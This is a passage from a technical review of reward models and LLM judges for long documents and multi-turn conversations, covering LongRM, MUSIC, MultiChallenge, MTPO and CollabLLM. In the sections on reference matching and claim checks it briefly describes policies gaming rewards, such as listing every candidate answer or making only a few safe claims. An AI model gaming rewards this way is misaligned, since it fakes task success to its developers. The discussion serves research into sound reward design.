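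The first method was position interpolation. Language models encode each token's position, and this judge had learned to use positions up to 32K. Interpolation rescales the encoding so that 128K positions fit into that range. In the simplest version, token 100,000 gets the encoding that token 25,000 had before. The team used YaRN, which needs no training and rescales the parts of the encoding that represent short distances less than the other parts. YaRN still encodes short inputs slightly differently from how they were encoded when the judge learned to compare answers, which may be why the judge's accuracy on them fell.

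The second way was fine-tuning on long inputs. The paper's appendix describes padding ordinary training examples with empty text, or truncating them, to reach the target length. This trains the judge on long inputs but not on searching them, because the padding contains nothing that could be mistaken for evidence. It is a weak version of long-context fine-tuning, and better data might have improved the results.

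Neither way addresses the broken formats and contradictory explanations in the judges' outputs, which LongRM's two training stages target directly.

### Short-to-long synthesis

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on written judgments. Even strong models are unreliable judges at 128K tokens, so the team has a strong model write each judgment from a short version of the problem, then makes the problem long again.

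Weaker models first answer questions about long contexts, producing answers of varied quality. The team then keeps only the chunks of context that matter for judging each answer. A stronger model reads these chunks, the question, the reference answer and the answer under review, and writes an analysis and a score. The team then adds discarded chunks back until the context reaches the target length. The model in training sees this full context without the reference answer, and learns to reproduce the stronger model's judgment.

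This works only if the discarded chunks are irrelevant. If one of them corrects a figure in a critical chunk, a judgment that was correct for the short context becomes wrong for the long one. The paper reports no check for such cases.

The synthesis also varies by task. For summaries, the team places a passage between two tags in a long text and trains the model to judge a summary of that passage alone. This teaches the model to ignore surrounding text, but it is easier than judging a summary of an entire report, where the model must also identify what is important.

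The team mixes in ordinary preference data to protect accuracy on short inputs. The second stage uses 80,000 of these preference pairs, drawn from two public datasets, alongside 6,300 other examples. Both stages take under 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Consistency voting and the preference loss

The second stage trains the model to prefer judgments whose explanation fits the verdict. Several strong reward models score the two answers separately and explain each score, which keeps them from choosing a winner first and then finding reasons. The majority decides which answer is better, and items without a clear majority are left out. Training then uses an explanation from the majority as the preferred judgment and explanations from the minority as rejected ones.

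In the main text, the votes come from a set of different reward models, but one passage in the appendix describes them as several samples from a single model. Samples from one model share its systematic errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among different models that the label is right.

The loss is a variant of DPO for long contexts, called LOGO:

loss = −log σ( (β / |J_w|) · log π(J_w) − (β / (V · |J_l|)) · Σ log π(J_l) − γ )

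- π(J) is the probability that the model in training writes judgment J, given the question, the context and the candidate answers.
- J_w is the winning judgment and J_l a losing one. The sum runs over all losing judgments.
- |J_w| and |J_l| are their lengths in tokens. Dividing by length stops a judgment from scoring worse just because it is longer.
- V is the number of losing judgments per item, here 2.
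- β sets how strongly differences in probability count.
- γ is a margin, the lead that the winning judgment should have.
- σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

Ordinary DPO compares the probability the model assigns to each response with the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model. LOGO doesn't use a frozen copy, which saves memory when training on inputs of up to 128K tokens.

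### One training item from start to finish

This example is invented but follows the paper's steps. The context is 100,000 tokens of town council records, and the question is how far a bridge went over its approved budget. One passage gives the approved budget as 4.2 million. Another, far away, gives the final cost as 5.1 million. A third mentions an early proposal of 3.8 million. The reference answer is 0.9 million.

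Two weaker models read the records. Model A answers 0.9 million, and Model B answers 1.3 million because it subtracted the early proposal instead of the approved budget.

A stronger model now gets the question, the reference, B's answer and the two critical passages, about 1,000 tokens in all. Its instructions define a 10 as an answer that considers all the key clues and analyses them correctly, and a 4 as one that uses a few correctly but misses most. The model writes that B's answer has the right final cost but the wrong budget and gives it a 4. It gives A's answer a 10.

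The team then restores the other 99,000 tokens, including the passage about the early proposal, and removes the score definitions from the instructions. In the first stage of training, the model reads this longer prompt and learns to write the stronger model's analysis of B, followed by the score of 4.

For the second stage, five judges score both answers separately. Three score A higher and two score B higher, one on the grounds that 3.8 million was the budget. A is therefore labeled the better answer. One of the majority's explanations becomes the winning judgment, and the two dissenting explanations become the losing judgments.

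The paper's appendix lists β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, but the main text swaps the two values. The appendix is almost certainly right, so its values are the ones to use when reimplementing the method. Suppose the model in training assigns the winning judgment an average log-probability of −0.6 per token and the losing ones −1.0, a gap of 0.4. With the appendix's values, the term inside σ is 2.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. With the main text's values, the term is 0.5 × 0.4 − 2.5 = −2.3 and the loss is 2.40. Raising that term to zero would take a gap of 5, which means each token of a losing judgment would be about 150 times less likely on average than a token of the winning one.

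### What the training gained

*LongRM* gives results for four base models, two of them existing judges and two general models. The first three columns of figures are average scores on Long-RewardBench, and the last three are scores on RewardBench, which has short inputs:

| Base model | Long: before | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Short: before | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 84.4 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
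| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

Short-context accuracy held steady or rose for three of the four models. Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points, which the team attributes to sensitivity to the new training data and leaves for later work. On long inputs, the best of the trained models scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (40.9) and Qwen2.5-72B (42.7).

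These averages include the ranking items, whose chance level is uncertain, so the pairwise items are easier to interpret. Qwen3-8B's pairwise accuracy, weighted by the number of items per task, rose from about 41% to 61%, close to Gemini's 59%. It started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the gain must come from giving usable verdicts more often rather than from better judgment.

The results by length suggest that this part is large. At 8K, the four models' accuracy barely changed, from between 48% and 58% before training to between 52% and 55% after it. At 128K, Qwen3-8B went from 25.2% to 87.0% and Con-J from 0.8% to 73.9%. But Qwen2.5-72B reached 80.8% at that length with no special training, so the 128K pairs seem fairly easy for a judge that can process the input and return a verdict. Selene-Mini is perhaps the best guide to how much the models' reading improved, because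 it already answered mostly in the right format. Its pairwise accuracy rose from about 57% to 63%.

Format errors can't affect the scalar variant, so it provides a further check. The team trained two scalar models with the Bradley–Terry loss on its long-context pairs. On average, GRM-Llama3-8B rose from 47.6 to 50.5 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B from 50.1 to 52.4. The appendix describes the improvement as consistent across all tasks, but its own figures contradict this. Skywork gained almost 10 points on document questions but lost 7 each on summaries and safety, so its pairwise accuracy stayed at 72%. Its average rose because of the ranking items. Even before this training, Skywork scored higher than any of the four generative models did after training.

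The paper does not test the effect of removing short-to-long synthesis alone or voting alone. The table reports the two training stages separately, and the first brings most of the gain. But that stage also teaches the output format, so a simpler recipe that taught only the format on long inputs might have achieved much of the same gain.

The team also used its reward models to improve a policy. For each of 4,000 long prompts, the policy wrote two answers, the reward model picked one, and the policy trained on that answer. Llama-3.1-8B's average on LongBench, a test of long-document tasks, rose from 34.97 to 35.90, but fell to 34.56 when the original Con-J picked the answers. Qwen3-8B's average rose from 37.81 to 38.01, a gain of 0.2 points that could easily be noise.

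General models have since reduced the need for this kind of training. The larger judges that Subramanian tested in 2026 all got more than 70% of the Long-RewardBench pairs right without LongRM's training. Training a dedicated judge still makes sense when a large one would be too expensive, since reinforcement learning can require millions of judgments.

### Checking claims, or checking only the answer

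Developers training long-context policies in 2026 often avoid a single overall verdict on a long document. Beam's training uses two substitutes side by side.

Reflection continues LongReward's approach to faithfulness. It puts 2 to 40 documents on the same topic into one context and generates requests that need several of them, such as a comparison or a chain of four to seven lookups and calculations. One judge checks that the context supports every claim in the reply. Another uses a reference answer as a guide to check that the reply addresses every part of the request.

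The second substitute needs no judge. Reflection starts from database tables and generates an SQL query. The database engine computes the answer and identifies the rows it depends on. The pipeline writes those rows out as documents, mixes in distracting ones and poses the query to the policy in natural language. A simple rule then compares the policy's answer with the computed one. Queries that filter rows become retrieval tasks, those that rank or add up rows become reasoning tasks, and those that use an earlier result become multi-step questions.

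Reflection's reason is that judges become less reliable as the input grows. It reports no measurement of this, and Subramanian's results support the claim better for small judges than for GPT-5.6, whose accuracy hardly fell up to 32K. Checking a computed answer also takes almost no compute and gives the policy no judge to exploit. After training that included both environments, Beam scored 67% on LongBench-v2, a harder successor to LongBench. Reflection doesn't report how much either environment contributed.

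A reward can also check an answer against a reference answer instead of the document when the answer isn't computed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, reward the policy for the share of the reference's words that appear in its final answer. For two of their eight datasets, a language model judges the answer instead. In one, the policy could get full reward by listing every candidate, because "Lake Tana or Lake Victoria" contains all the words of "Lake Tana". The other contains maths problems, where the same number can be written in several forms. Trained with this simple reward on about 14,000 varied examples, three Qwen3 models gained 7.2, 3.2 and 6.4 points on average over seven long-context benchmarks.

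Reflection also guards against lists of candidate answers in its web-search training. An answer that doesn't match the reference exactly gets no reward if it is longer than 150 characters and more than 4.5 times the reference's length. A judge then decides whether each remaining inexact answer is equivalent to the reference, which it can do without reading any web pages.

Claim checks alone can't detect omissions. A summary of a safety report can pass every check while leaving out the one serious finding, and a policy can raise its score by making only a few safe claims. LongReward's completeness score and Reflection's second judge are meant to catch omissions, but both require surveying the whole context, which claim checks avoid. Claim checks are also poor at verifying conclusions that depend on many passages at once or on something being absent from the context.

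Matching against a reference works only when a question has one short, known answer. It can't score a summary, an explanation or advice based on a document, because two good responses can share few words. It also doesn't show how the policy reached its answer, so a policy that guessed correctly or remembered the fact from training gets the same reward as one that found the passage.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, try to reward the reading as well. Their policy quotes passages from the document as it reasons, and a small frozen model measures how much easier each quote is to predict with the question and the document in view than without them:

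reward for a quote = 1 − L(quote, given question and document) / L(quote)

L is the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high for text to which the frozen model assigns low probability. If L falls from 3.0 to 0.6, the reward for the quote is 0.8. The total reward is the average over all quotes plus the ordinary reward for a correct answer. On LongBench-v2, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% with this reward, compared with 32.8% when only the answer was rewarded. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.4%, compared with 30.4%.

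The measure detects invented quotes better than irrelevant ones, because any passage copied word for word becomes easy to predict once the model has the document, whether or not it helps answer the question. The gain may also depend on the training data. Xu and colleagues brought Qwen3-8B to 36.3% on the same benchmark by rewarding only the final answer. They started from a different version of the model and used different data, so the matching score doesn't show which reward is better. Yu and colleagues would still need to repeat their comparison on data as varied as Xu's to show that the extra reward is necessary.

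## MUSIC: training on conversations that differ in more than the last turn

A reward model for long documents scores one answer, but scoring a whole conversation also requires scoring the policy's earlier turns. Training pairs that differ only in the last reply can't teach a model to do this, because the shared history cancels in the loss. Li and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind therefore developed MUSIC (MUlti-Step Instruction Contrast), which adds pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. A language model writes both versions and makes one worse on purpose, which avoids paying people to compare them.

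### How MUSIC makes a pair

MUSIC starts from a conversation in an existing preference dataset. If the conversation has H turns, the program picks a number h between 1 and H at random and keeps the first h turns. This opening becomes the start of two branches, one "chosen" and one "rejected". A language model continues both, playing the user and the assistant under different prompts. Each round has four steps:

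1. On each branch, the simulated user reads the conversation so far and writes the next message.
2. On the chosen branch, the simulated assistant answers that message.
3. On the rejected branch, a hidden prompt tells the assistant to make up a request that is closely related to the user's message but differs in meaning. The assistant then writes a good answer to the made-up request that is a poor answer to the real one.
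4. The program adds the user's message and the assistant's answer to each transcript and throws the made-up request away.

After at most five rounds, the two transcripts form a training pair. Nobody checks the label, because the chosen branch should be better by construction. The reward model trains on the old and new pairs together, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores of whole conversations.

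In an invented example, a user asks what to grow on a shady balcony and the assistant suggests lettuce. In both the chosen and rejected conversations, the user then asks how often to water it. The chosen assistant explains how to tell from the soil, and the user moves on to harvesting and learns to pick the outer leaves first. The rejected assistant replaces the watering question with one about feeding lettuce and gives a clear, accurate account of fertiliser schedules. The user still doesn't know how often to water and asks again. The assistant replaces this question with one about what kind of water is best, and recommends rainwater. The replacement questions don't appear in the transcript, which shows only the user asking twice about watering and getting well-written answers to other questions.

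### What the pairs can teach

The rejected replies are good near-miss negatives. They are fluent and on topic, so a reward model can't rank them by writing quality and has to compare each reply with the user's message.

In MUSIC's pairs, the history term no longer cancels, because the two branches have different histories after the opening. But MUSIC degrades every simulated turn on the rejected branch, including the last, so a reward model can rank the pairs correctly by scoring only the last reply. This leaves only a weak incentive to score the earlier turns. If the model already separates the last replies by 2 points, the loss is 0.13, and widening the gap to 4 points by also scoring the earlier turns would lower it by only 0.11.

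The pairs also omit the most important case for ranking whole conversations, in which the conversation with the worse history ends with the better reply. A simple change would be to degrade a random selection of turns and sometimes leave the last one intact, so that the reward model has to detect faults in earlier turns.

A second limitation is that a reader can spot the faults from the user's latest message and the reply alone, because the hidden prompt replaces that message. The prompt includes no instruction to make errors that depend on earlier turns, such as forgetting an allergy the user mentioned five turns ago. Li and colleagues give inconsistency with previous turns as an example of what the rejected replies may contain, but their prompt would produce it only by accident. Natural errors often depend on earlier turns, as many of those in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* did.

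The procedure may also leave clues that have little to do with the quality of the replies. The rejected branch probably contains more repeated questions, and a reward model could learn to give a conversation a lower score whenever the user asks something twice. That would often be right, because people repeat themselves when an assistant fails them, but it is not the same as judging the answer. The hidden prompt also has a different format from the ordinary assistant prompt, which could affect the length or style of the replies. Li and colleagues don't report comparing the two sets of replies on these points.

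### The experiment

The original data came from Skywork's set of 80,000 preference pairs, limited to dialogues of at most five turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both the user and the assistant in the new conversations. Li and colleagues had about 73,000 original pairs and 31,000 MUSIC pairs that fit within the 2,048-token limit. A conversation with one opening turn and five simulated ones fits only if each turn, counting both question and answer, averages under about 340 tokens, so the replies must have been short.

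They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into two scalar reward models, a baseline trained on the original pairs and another trained on both sets of pairs. The main test was best-of-N over three turns, starting from 1,000 prompts from Anthropic HH (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness) and UltraInteract (reasoning problems). Gemini 1.5 Pro again played the user, and an ordinary Gemma-2-9B-Instruct played the assistant. At each turn, the assistant wrote 2, 4 or 8 replies, the reward model picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversation with the one guided by the baseline, judging each pair of conversations twice, once in each order.

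With Gemini as the judge, conversations guided by the MUSIC-trained model had higher win rates on both prompt sets, and the margin generally grew as N increased. Li and colleagues plot the win rates but don't state them in the text. Both reward models did much better than greedy decoding, in which the assistant always takes the most probable next token and no reward model selects among replies.

RewardBench served as a check on single-turn accuracy (in per cent):

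| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 85.7 | 91.9 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork and MUSIC | 87.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |

Reasoning accounts for almost two thirds of the overall rise. Li and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that coherent multi-turn dialogues may help a reward model assess reasoning steps.

### Why the gain may not come from the extra turns

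In the best-of-N test, all the candidates at a given turn follow the same conversation, so the reward model never compares two different histories, and the conversation's score cancels here too. The better results must come from better scoring of the next reply. That is useful, but the test can't show whether MUSIC achieved its goal of teaching reward models to judge conversations as a whole.

Li and colleagues could have run a more direct test with existing data. Gemini had already chosen between pairs of finished conversations, so they could have scored the same pairs with both reward models and counted how often each gave the higher score to the conversation Gemini chose. Comparing the scores with human choices would have been an even better test.

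The experiment also lacks a control for the amount of data. The second model was trained on 31,000 more pairs than the baseline, all with carefully made near-miss negatives. To test whether contrast over several turns matters, Li and colleagues would need a third model trained on 31,000 pairs that Gemini wrote in the same way but degraded only in the last turn. This control is more important because accuracy also rose on RewardBench, even though most of its single-turn items contain no earlier replies to score.

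Training length may also have put the baseline at a slight disadvantage. Both models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, which is about 2.2 passes through the data for the baseline and 1.5 for the other model. Li and colleagues recommend fewer than two passes to limit overfitting.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user in the test and judged the results, but did not select the replies. Because it wrote both conversations in each training pair, training should give the reward model little preference for Gemini's general style. But the pairs still reflect Gemini's criteria for what counts as answering a question, and a reward model trained on those criteria could be expected to select replies that Gemini rates highly. The judging prompt, which Li and colleagues adapted from a single-turn one, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of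 detail, but not consistency between turns. They acknowledge the reliance on language models and the short conversations, and suggest testing against human annotations.

### How well a plain judge reads a conversation

Gemini's verdicts are the only evidence for MUSIC's multi-turn gains, so it matters how well an LLM judge can assess a conversation. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judging against human raters on faults that depend on earlier turns. The benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, averaging five turns and about 1,230 words. Each ends with a user message, and the policy writes the reply.

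The conversations test four abilities. Instruction retention means following a rule from the first turn to the end, such as never recommending films with an adult rating. Inference memory means using an earlier detail without being reminded of it, such as a user's nut allergy when they ask for dessert recipes several turns later. Version editing means working with an earlier draft of a plan or text when the user refers back to it. Self-coherence means standing by a correct earlier answer when the user misremembers it.

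Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared two ways of using an LLM judge, mainly GPT-4o. The plain judge read the whole conversation along with general criteria for passing and failing. For the other method, a person wrote a yes-or-no question for each item, which the judge could answer from the last reply alone. For the allergy item, the question is whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Agreement with human raters was as follows (in per cent):

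| Ability | Plain judge | Judge with a question for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44.4 | 92.3 |
| Inference memory | 37.5 | 94.6 |
| Version editing | 31.8 | 94.9 |
| Self-coherence | 31.1 | 94.1 |
| Overall | 37.3 | 94.0 |

The plain judge's 37% agreement with people is worse than it may look. People passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them 77% of the time. If the plain judge always gave a usable verdict, it must have passed at least half of the replies that people failed, and possibly four fifths of them. In training, a judge like this would reward policies for the mistakes the benchmark tests for.

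The conversations were not typical, though, because raters kept one only if at least three of six leading models failed on it. GPT-4o was one of the six and passed about 13% of the items. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that a model that misses the allergy when answering may well miss it when judging. A plain judge would probably do better on ordinary conversations, and newer models should do better too.

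A judge that failed every reply would reach 77% agreement, so the 94% also needs correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa does this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Calculated from the pass rates, kappa is about 0.83 for the judge given a question for each item. This is similar to the results in *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a version for spoken dialogue, where six judges with written criteria reached between 0.77 and 0.87.

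These figures don't show that the judge understands conversations, because the person who wrote the question had already done the hard part by noticing the allergy, working out that it applied to dessert and turning it into a check on a single reply. A language model could write the questions instead, but it would have to notice the allergy first. Human work is also slow. Trained raters needed 74 minutes on average to finish one MultiChallenge item, even when starting from a machine-written draft. At that rate, 31,000 items, the number MUSIC generated, would take about 38,000 hours.

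Scale AI has since made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) report that this raised agreement with people by more than 5 percentage points over the previous set-up. If the old judge's agreement was still 94%, as in the original paper, the new judge's would be about 99%. They also revised 54 items, about a fifth of the benchmark, to remove ambiguities. On Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, last updated in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 63.4%. The best score in the original paper was 41.4%. Version editing remained the hardest ability, with a best score of 57.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 53.6% when it took the benchmark itself, so with a question written for each item, a model can evidently check replies that it could not reliably have written. The leaderboard does not include newer models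 such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5.

### Accuracy by number of turns

There appears to be no published test that measures how reward-model accuracy in ordinary chat changes from one turn to many while everything else stays fixed. Plan-RewardBench has a breakdown by turn count, but for tool-using agents. For chat, the closest evidence comes from Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, who tested three scalar reward models and GPT-4o on conversations with at least four user messages, and again on those with at least seven (accuracy in per cent):

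| Reward model or judge | WildFeedback, 4+ | 7+ | Nectar, 4+ | 7+ | Anthropic HH, 4+ | 7+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 78.7 | 78.8 | 72.1 | 70.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| QRM-27B | 72.3 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| INF-ORM-70B | 84.1 | 84.3 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 79.7 | 57.6 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 75.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 81.8 | 57.8 | 55.3 |

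The scalar models' scores change by at most 1.5 points. GPT-4o's change more, but they rise on Nectar and fall on Anthropic HH, so the dataset matters more than the number of turns. GPT-4o's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because Ramnath and colleagues counted it as right only if it chose the better reply in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model that guessed.

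The comparison understates any effect of length because the longer conversations belong to both groups. If half of the conversations with four or more user messages had at least seven, a drop of 1.5 points would mean a gap of 3 points between the longer and shorter ones, which is still small. Some very long inputs crashed the reward models because of memory problems and were counted as errors, which may have exaggerated the drop.

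The results suggest that scalar reward models can choose the next reply in a long chat about as well as in a medium one. But the pairs differ only in the last reply, so the results don't show whether the models can tell a good conversation from a bad one. The cancellation argument gives reason to doubt that they can. Many last replies may also be easy to rank without the history. The comparison has no single-turn group, so the models could already have lost accuracy before the fourth message.

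Ramnath and colleagues also tried to help GPT-4o follow the conversation by prompting it to label what each turn is doing, such as asking a question, giving feedback or thanking someone, before it picks a reply. This raised accuracy on the test split of Anthropic HH from 55.9% to 59.8%. Passing the undecided pairs on to two further prompts raised accuracy to 64.1% by settling more pairs, but the share of correct verdicts among decided pairs fell from 71% to 67%.

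Evidence about whole conversations is even thinner. *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of single turns and of complete conversations that mix text and images. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations. The judges may have lost track of earlier turns, but the rating criteria also differed. Single turns were rated on criteria such as image quality, while whole conversations were rated on helpfulness and awareness of context, which may be harder to agree on at any length. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a multi-turn benchmark harder than one on general helpfulness, but the questions differed too, not only the number of turns.

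A cleaner test of the last reply would be fairly easy to build from matched prompts like those of Graf and colleagues. A developer could show the reward model the same two candidate replies twice, once after the full conversation and once after a single message with the same information. Any drop in accuracy with the full conversation would then come from spreading the information over turns.

Testing the scores of earlier turns requires labels for those turns, and people may not agree on them. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, included an attempt to measure how replies get worse from turn to turn. The clinicians' labels for individual turns had a kappa of about 0.03, hardly better than chance, compared with 0.64 for the final turn of the same conversations. The researchers withdrew the measurement.

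## CollabLLM and multi-turn preference learning: crediting a reply for later turns

A reward model that scores the earlier turns of a conversation has to judge them partly by what happens afterwards. A reply can look worse to a rater than the alternative and still lead to a better result. Clarifying questions are the usual example.

### A clarifying question scored in two ways

Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, but doesn't say whether to keep punctuation or drop common words such as "the". Reply A guesses what the user wants and provides a complete, tidy function. Reply B asks the user. A rater who sees only these two replies might give A 0.8 and B 0.4, because only A contains code.

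Suppose A's guess is right 40% of the time, and the conversation then gets a final score of 0.9. When the guess is wrong, the user has to find and explain the fault, and the conversation scores 0.35 on average. If the assistant asks first, 90% of users give a useful answer and their conversations score 0.85, slightly below 0.9 because of the extra turn. The other 10% give up, and their conversations score 0.

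expected final score after A = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.57

expected final score after B = 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.765

In reinforcement learning, this expected final score is the reply's Q-value. The rater scores A 0.4 points higher, but B's Q-value is almost 0.2 higher. In this invented example, answering at once would be better if A's guess were right more than about 75% of the time, so a reward that always favours questions would also be wrong.

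### Comparing whole conversations

One solution is to stop rating single replies. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing how the user reacts and what the assistant does with the answer. They therefore collect preferences between two finished conversations that start from the same prompt. The conversations can differ from the first reply onwards, so the score of the earlier turns no longer cancels in the loss. (MUSIC, by Li and colleagues, creates pairs like this artificially.)

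Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that a conversation held by policy π is preferred to one held by policy π′. The objective is

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

The aim is to find a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. Every policy ties with a copy of itself, so this win rate can't exceed 50%. A policy that reaches 50% is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. This objective still works when preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a single score per conversation, as in the Bradley–Terry model, can't represent. The full objective also penalises drift from the starting policy, as ordinary RLHF does.

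A verdict on two conversations doesn't show which replies earned it. Lang and colleagues handle this credit assignment with a second network, which reads the conversation so far and predicts how the finished conversation will fare in the comparison. A reply gets credit if the conversation then does better than the network had predicted:

credit for reply y after history x = Q(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) is the result predicted before the reply, and Q(x, y) is the result expected after it. The competing conversation starts from the opening prompt rather than the current turn, so a reply has to lead to a better conversation than the policy could have produced by another route. Lang and colleagues prove that their algorithm, MTPO (Multi-turn Preference Optimization), converges to the equilibrium in an idealised setting where the policy can be set separately for every state. For language models, they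 use an approximation without that guarantee.

The main test of MTPO is a simulated lesson. The policy plays a teacher, and another model plays a student with a preferred way of learning that the teacher doesn't know at first. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences and judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the best version of MTPO won 96% of the time against supervised fine-tuning alone, at least 93% against RLHF trained on ratings of single replies, and 86% against RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on whole conversations. This multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 82% of the time with the same policy size but only 55% with a 770-million-parameter policy, so its advantage was not stable across the two sizes.

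Another baseline continued the conversation to the end from each of two candidate replies, then labeled the replies according to which ending was better. RLHF on these labels did no better than RLHF on direct ratings of the replies, winning 48.5% of comparisons judged by a smaller model, even though the labels should have captured the value of a clarifying question. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels become outdated as the policy changes, because they reflect how the old policy would have continued. The labels also compare only continuations of one shared conversation.

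In a second environment, the policy sells cars and the true reward is the sale price. MTPO learned from preference data alone and reached 58.6, while ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the price reached 58.4. Preferences between whole conversations therefore seem to be enough to replace the reward in this environment.

No people took part in either experiment. In the lesson, the judge's instructions emphasise clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and describe these as qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The win rates therefore don't show that students learned more. Lang and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the models are small and the environments are simulated.

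### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's expected final score directly. For each candidate reply, the policy and a language model playing the user continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

reward for reply m = average over simulated futures F of R(h + m + F, given g)

Here h is the conversation up to the user's latest message and g is the user's goal. AgentPRM applies the same idea of rollouts to an agent's steps. The score R of a conversation has three terms:

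R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement score

- The task score compares the final solution in the conversation with a reference, for example by running tests on code.
- The token penalty covers the text that the user has to read and write. λ sets its strength, and it can't exceed 1.
- The engagement score, from 0 to 1, comes from an LLM judge.

Wu and colleagues tried one, two and three simulated turns and recommend two as a compromise between quality and computation. In their example, which uses a request much like the one above, a helpfulness judge rated a direct answer higher than a reply that asked a question. The task score alone gave both replies zero, because the direct answer guessed the code wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three simulated turns, the question received a much higher reward than the guess.

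They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. In one, the user wants a document that resembles an existing article, and BLEU measures the overlap in wording. The others are coding and difficult school maths. The baselines were the untrained model and the same model with a prompt that encourages clarifying questions. The table shows the version of CollabLLM that keeps simulating new conversations as the policy changes, which should reduce the problem of outdated labels:

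| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (pass rate, %) | Maths (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| With a prompt to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better baseline. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. On 200 maths problems, a 4-point gain is eight more correct answers, which could be chance. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document task, but training rewarded engagement directly.

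The best evidence that simulating later turns helps is a comparison on the document task. Wu and colleagues trained one model with the same reward terms but no simulated turns. It did worse than the models trained with simulated turns, so the extra reward terms don't explain the whole gain.

The training also made the model ask more unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested the version trained on coding on a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. At these rates, CollabLLM chooses the right action more often than the original only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. If 10% were ambiguous, it would be right about 70% of the time and the original about 83%. The training could still be worthwhile,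 because an unnecessary question may be less of a problem for the user than a wrong answer.

### The study with real users

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. Fifty-seven percent of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the original. Users spent longer with the prompted version than with either of the others and complained that it kept asking the same questions.

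This is stronger evidence than the simulated tests because real people supplied both the answers and the ratings. But it covers only writing, and the participants rated their own documents. They also had to stay for at least eight turns, so they lost little by using one to answer a question. Some CollabLLM users complained that they had to repeat information they had already given, which a look-ahead of two turns may not penalise.

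### Dividing one score among the utterances

Simulating a future for every candidate takes many model calls. A cheaper option is to let the conversation finish, score it once and divide the credit afterwards. The simplest division gives every turn the same credit. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy holds several conversations from the same prompt and compares their results:

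credit = (result − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of four conversations succeed, every turn in the successful ones gets +1 and every turn in the failures gets −1. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, an error and its later correction in the same conversation therefore receive the same credit. If all four conversations fail, every turn gets zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

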